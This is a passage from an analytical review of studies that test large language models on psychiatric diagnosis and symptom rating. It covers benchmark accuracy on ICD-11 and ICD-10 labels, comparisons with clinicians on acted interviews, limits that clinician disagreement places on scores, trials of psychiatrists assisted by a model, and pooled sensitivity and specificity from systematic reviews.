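Scores fall when the labels become more specific. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MentalSeek-Dx*, built MentalDx Bench from 712 records, which 12 psychiatrists labelled under ICD-11, the World Health Organization's newer classification. Two senior psychiatrists judged each record independently, with a kappa above 0.8, and disagreements were settled in meetings. The labels cover 76 disorders in 16 categories, and the models had to pick both a category and a disorder from the full list.

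| Model | Category right | Disorder right | Disorder right, 97 mood disorder records | Disorder right, 72 anxiety records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 60% | 40% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81% | 54% | 38% | 67% |
| Qwen3-Max | 83% | 53% | 33% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76% | 53% | 41% | 54% |
| QwQ-32B | 76% | 48% | 41% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71% | 34% | 24% | 35% |
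| ClinicalGPT-R1 (medical) | 36% | 11% | 16% | 10% |

(The table shows 8 of the 18 models. The group sizes follow from the published percentages.)

No model named the exact disorder in more than 45% of the mood disorder records. ICD-11 separates a single depressive episode from recurrent depression, and type I from type II bipolar disorder, so many of these errors may come from misreading the patient's history rather than from overlooking the depression. They are still serious, since bipolar disorder needs different drugs from depression.

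QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, did much better than Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the same developer that is more than twice its size. This agrees with Sarma's results on the casebook, although in both comparisons the models differ in more than reasoning.

The researchers took 20 wrong answers from each of the 18 models and had 12 psychiatrists classify 30 each. The most common errors were faulty inference (25%), failure to identify the condition (22%) and omitted symptoms (21%). Sun, Yang and colleagues conclude that the models jump from symptom keywords to a label, whereas a psychiatrist lists possible diagnoses and rules them out. The error counts only loosely support this. There were 360 classifications for 360 errors, so only one person classified each, and ClinicalGPT-R1, which was wrong on nearly nine records in ten, contributed as many errors as Claude.

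A 14-billion-parameter model trained to sort symptoms, propose diagnoses and exclude alternatives outscored much larger general models, which is better evidence that these steps help. But the training also taught it diagnostic criteria, so the improvement may come from either the steps or the criteria.

MentalDx Bench excludes all patients with comorbidity and all ambiguous cases, and it deliberately covers a wide range of disorders. Mood disorders make up 14% of its records, compared with 37% of admissions in the six-centre study. The models would score differently on patients from an ordinary ward.

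*PsychBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did ask for comorbid diagnoses, giving 16 models 300 real cases from three Chinese centres and a list of 77 ICD-10 diagnoses. GPT-4 had the highest accuracy at 56%, and the average was 49%. These scores are for the primary diagnosis, so they don't show how often a model found the second disorder. Of the errors, 64% were about symptoms, such as missing psychosis or confusing depression with mania in bipolar patients. Another 18% were about the course of the illness, mainly confusing first-episode with recurrent depression. Mistakes about course may also explain the errors on the mood records in MentalDx Bench.

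The same study varied the prompts and looked at the length of the records:

- **Chain-of-thought prompts** lowered accuracy on the primary diagnosis. They also lowered the share of cases in which the model's first choice of drug matched the patient's actual treatment, from 10.7% to 9.2%.
- **One solved case** helped the models write summaries in the style of psychiatric notes. In a separate task on telling similar disorders apart, it left accuracy on the main diagnosis unchanged and slightly lowered accuracy on the alternatives.
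- **Longer records** made models with 8,000-token windows steadily worse at diagnosis. Models with windows of 32,000 tokens or more got worse at first, then improved on records longer than about 6,000 words.

Wang and colleagues think that past this point the benefit of extra detail outweighs the difficulty of reading it. But the long records belonged to different patients from the short ones, and these patients may have been easier to diagnose because they had been ill for longer. On multiple-choice questions about long records, models with large context windows did worst when the answer lay 20–40% of the way through. General reading tests have found a similar but more severe problem with evidence in the middle of a text.

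### Clinicians and models rating the same interviews

Lenz and colleagues compared models with clinicians, which the record studies did not do, but they used three acted interviews. The 108 clinicians came from three German hospitals. Most were doctors in specialist training (71%) or psychologists (11%), and half had three years of experience in psychiatry or less. Each watched one to three videos of an actor portraying depression, mania or schizophrenia, and marked 100 symptoms as present, absent or not assessable. The symptoms came from the AMDP system, which all the clinicians routinely used at work. Ten models did the same task from transcripts.

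| Interview | Average clinician | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians' most common rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 79% | 81% | 89% |
| Mania | 68% | 76% | 77% |
| Schizophrenia | 58% | 60% | 65% |

(The figures are shares of symptoms rated as the expert panel rated them. The last column follows from the published counts of errors.)

GPT-5.1 did as well as or slightly better than the average clinician, and its overall accuracy of 72% would have placed it at the 64th percentile of the clinicians. None of its three leads was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Lenz and colleagues warn that they picked the best of ten models after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in its favor.

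As a group, the clinicians were more accurate than GPT-5.1. Their most common rating was right for 231 of the 300 symptoms, while GPT-5.1's most common rating over three runs was right for 216. On depression, the group made 11 errors and GPT-5.1 made 20. Individual clinicians' accuracy ranged from 36% to 89%, so matching one clinician could mean very different levels of accuracy.

GPT-5.1 did badly on the nine of the 100 symptoms that depend on observation, such as blunted emotional expression and restlessness. It rated them 27 times across the three interviews and answered "not assessable" 17 times, but this was never the clinicians' most common rating. In the schizophrenia interview, it got all nine wrong. It also answered "not assessable" more often than the clinicians for the other 91 symptoms (19% against 11%). The clinicians tended to err the other way, inferring that a symptom was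 present or absent when the interview gave too little evidence.

Adding definitions of the symptoms to the prompt made little difference for the two best models, whose accuracy rose from 70% to 72%. Accuracy fell from 67% to 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66% to 53% for Qwen3-Next. The version with definitions also split the 100 symptoms across ten queries, so the definitions may not have caused the drop.

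More experienced raters are harder to match. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, ChatGPT-4o and expert raters scored ten acted patients on the Hamilton scale, a clinician-rated measure of depression. Both agreed closely with the scores written into the scripts (intraclass correlations of 0.97 for ChatGPT and 0.99 for the experts), but the experts were significantly better on 10 of the 21 items and on the total. The difference on the total is borderline, because the reported p-value of 0.027 comes from a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. The sample is also small, and the comparison favours raters who think like the senior experts who wrote and acted out the scripts.

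### Why disagreement between clinicians limits a model's score

If clinicians disagree about a patient, at least one of them is wrong, and the reference label may be the wrong one. Suppose the label for a yes/no question comes from one clinician who is right with probability *a*, and that different clinicians make their mistakes independently. Two clinicians will then agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

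If two clinicians are each right 90% of the time (*a* = 0.9), they agree 82% of the time. A model as accurate as the clinicians would also match the label 82% of the time, and a model that was never wrong would match it only 90% of the time. An accuracy of 82% could therefore be respectable, and an accuracy of 97% would be suspicious.

Studies of diagnosis usually report kappa instead. If half of the patients have the disorder and clinicians err equally often in both directions, then

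kappa = (2*a* − 1)².

The kappa of 0.65 that Di Forti and colleagues found for anxiety disorders corresponds to *a* ≈ 0.90. The DSM-5 field trials themselves reported a pooled kappa of only 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder, lower than the 0.34 given in *The Neurobiological Mechanisms of Generalized Anxiety Disorder and Chronic Stress*. A kappa of 0.20 corresponds to *a* ≈ 0.72, so a flawless model would appear wrong more than a quarter of the time. The limit is tighter for comorbidity. If the labels for two disorders are each right for 90% of patients and their errors are independent, both labels are right for only 81%, and no model could be expected to score higher on exact match.

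Researchers can raise the limit by using several clinicians. With *a* = 0.9, the majority view of three independent clinicians is right 97% of the time, which is one reason to prefer the panels that Lenz and colleagues and MentalDx Bench used. Removing ambiguous cases, as both record studies did, also raises the limit, but it excludes the patients clinicians would have disagreed about.

A model can beat the limit if its errors match the labeller's. This can easily happen with patient records, since the notes may reflect the same opinion as the diagnosis. A high score on records can therefore mean that the model has recovered the clinician's opinion, which is useful for checking paperwork but doesn't provide an independent one.

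### Clinicians working with a model

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model helps psychiatrists. Twenty junior, 20 intermediate and 20 senior psychiatrists diagnosed cases, distinguished the diagnosis from similar disorders and recommended drugs, with and without a model. Two specialists scored their answers.

| Psychiatrists | Score alone | Score with model | p-value | Seconds per case alone | Seconds per case with model |
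|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 22.9 | 26.3 | 0.013 | 536 | 293 |
| Intermediate | 26.4 | 27.9 | 0.276 | 337 | 217 |
| Senior | 29.0 | 30.2 | 0.242 | 524 | 400 |

The juniors gained the most. With help, they scored about as well as the intermediate group did alone, and they took little more than half as long. The other two groups' improvements could be due to chance, as could the time the seniors saved (p = 0.705). With 20 people per group, the study may have missed modest benefits for those two groups.

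Most psychiatrists in every group got full marks for the diagnosis without the model, though its help seemed to prevent a few mistakes. The clearest benefit was that the junior and intermediate groups considered a more complete set of alternative diagnoses. The juniors' average accuracy in choosing drugs was also 14% higher with the model. Models on their own averaged about 50% on the primary diagnosis, so the psychiatrists either ignored a lot of bad advice or had easier cases and more generous marking than the models did.

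Lenz and colleagues simulated using a model to settle disagreements between clinicians. They formed 2,091 pairs of clinicians who had rated the same video. The pairs disagreed on 35.5% of the symptoms, and a third opinion decided those ratings.

| Share of disputed symptoms settled correctly | Random choice between the two | Board-certified clinician | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 42% | 63% | 69% |
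| Mania | 46% | 68% | 71% |
| Schizophrenia | 41% | 59% | 52% |

GPT-5.1 was about as useful as a board-certified colleague on depression and mania, and less useful on schizophrenia, where it couldn't see the patient. The senior opinions came from only three to nine people per video, so the small differences between the last two columns are unreliable. No clinician in this simulation saw the model's answer, so the results can't show whether a doctor would trust it too much or dismiss it.

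### Pooled results from many studies

The best attempt to combine the evidence is a systematic review by Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026), *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, which covers work published up to March 2026. They found 66 studies of general-purpose models, 29 of them on screening or diagnosis. Of those, 13 used written or simulated cases, 14 used existing data, and 2 collected data from people during the study.

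Only eight studies reported sensitivity and specificity in a form that the reviewers could combine. They pooled the results separately for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Estimates | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Prediction interval for sensitivity | Specificity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 0.83 (0.38–0.97) | 0.02–1.00 | 0.77 (0.52–0.91) |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0.70 (0.13–0.97) | 0.00–1.00 | 0.96 (0.95–0.96) |
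| GPT-3 | 5 | 0.61 (0.33–0.82) | 0.10–0.96 | 0.94 (0.88–0.96) |

The confidence interval measures the uncertainty in the average across studies. The prediction interval is the range in which the result of a new, similar study would probably fall. For GPT-4, this range is 2% to 100%, so the pooled 83% is no use for predicting how many cases the model would find in a particular clinic.

The results vary so much partly because the studies measured different things. They cover depression, anxiety, PTSD and suicide risk, and their reference labels include questionnaires, psychiatrists' diagnoses, annotations of hospital notes and written cases with a known answer. More than 90% of the variation in GPT-4's sensitivity and specificity reflects real differences between studies rather than chance (I² of 91% and 95%). Leung and colleagues caution against reading the figures as accuracy for any one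 disorder. The models' ranking is also doubtful because each estimate comes from a different set of studies, and GPT-4's higher sensitivity and lower specificity could result from a greater tendency to answer "yes".

The table's prediction interval for GPT-3.5's specificity, 0.95 to 0.96, is also hard to believe. It is no wider than the confidence interval, even though the review reports high variation between studies (an I² of 82%).

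Of the 48 non-randomised studies in the review, 29 met at least four of five quality criteria. The most common weakness was an unrepresentative or poorly described sample. In 6 studies the sample did not represent the people the tool was meant for, and in 15 it was unclear whether it did. Leung and colleagues still rated the certainty of the evidence on screening and diagnosis as low. They rated it higher, at moderate, only for documentation and monitoring, where a model summarises or extracts what a clinician has already written.

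The scoping review by Lokadjaja and colleagues surveys the field without pooling results. According to its table, 22 of the 31 studies on diagnosis tested only untuned models, and the other 9 also tested versions with extra training for the task. Several of those nine found that the extra training helped. In one, GPT-4 was the best untuned model at detecting depression from interviews, but a tuned GPT-3.5 did better. Only 7 of the 31 studies used clinical datasets.

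After removing duplicates, the reviewers had 2,128 papers, and they discarded 1,601 of them because the journals weren't in the top quarter of their field. They also left out preprints, where much of the work on language models first appears. The proportions therefore describe highly ranked journals better than the whole field, and the reviewers suspect that journals favour positive results.

*Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* gives a more optimistic summary, with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.84 for depression and anxiety. But most of the articles it covers reported no confidence intervals, so its charts show only point estimates.

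### Screening patients during care

No published study appears to have used a language model to screen patients for depression during ordinary care and then measured whether more of them got the right diagnosis or treatment. The closest studies each lack an important part of this design.

Leung's review includes two prospective screening studies, both modest advances. One found that a model's ratings of the mood in people's short written answers predicted whether their depression would worsen soon afterwards, which is closer to monitoring than to diagnosis. For the other, *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models* (2026), Jin, Hu and colleagues (not the PsyEval team) built a short version of the Beck depression questionnaire into a conversation with a language model and tried it on 115 people, 28 of whom had a diagnosis of depression. They reported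 that it detected 89.3% of the depressed participants (25 of 28), with 11.5% false positives (10 of 87). The true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%. Because the conversation went through the questionnaire's symptoms, the study, like LlaMADRS, doesn't test detection in ordinary conversation.

Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*, had 132 adults complete the PHQ-9 both on their own and with a chatbot that could clarify the questions. This feasibility study took place outside clinical care.

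A Stanford study, *Leveraging Large Language Models and Patient Portal Messages*, simulated screening on existing records, although the paper describes it as prospective. It tested whether models could have flagged depression earlier from messages that heart patients had sent to their doctors. All the patients were later diagnosed with depression, so the study can't show how often the models would raise false alarms among patients who never became depressed.

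Research outside mental health has progressed further. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) cites a prospective feasibility study of a diagnostic chatbot for general medicine in primary care, which *The Lancet* published in October 2026.

Primary care is also where a screening tool could make the most difference. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues cite an estimate that primary care doctors recognise only about half of patients with depression unless the patient brings up a related complaint. A model that only agreed with the doctors would miss the same patients. To show that a model finds patients whom doctors miss, a study would need to give every patient an independent assessment such as the SCID, including those whom neither the doctor nor the model had flagged.
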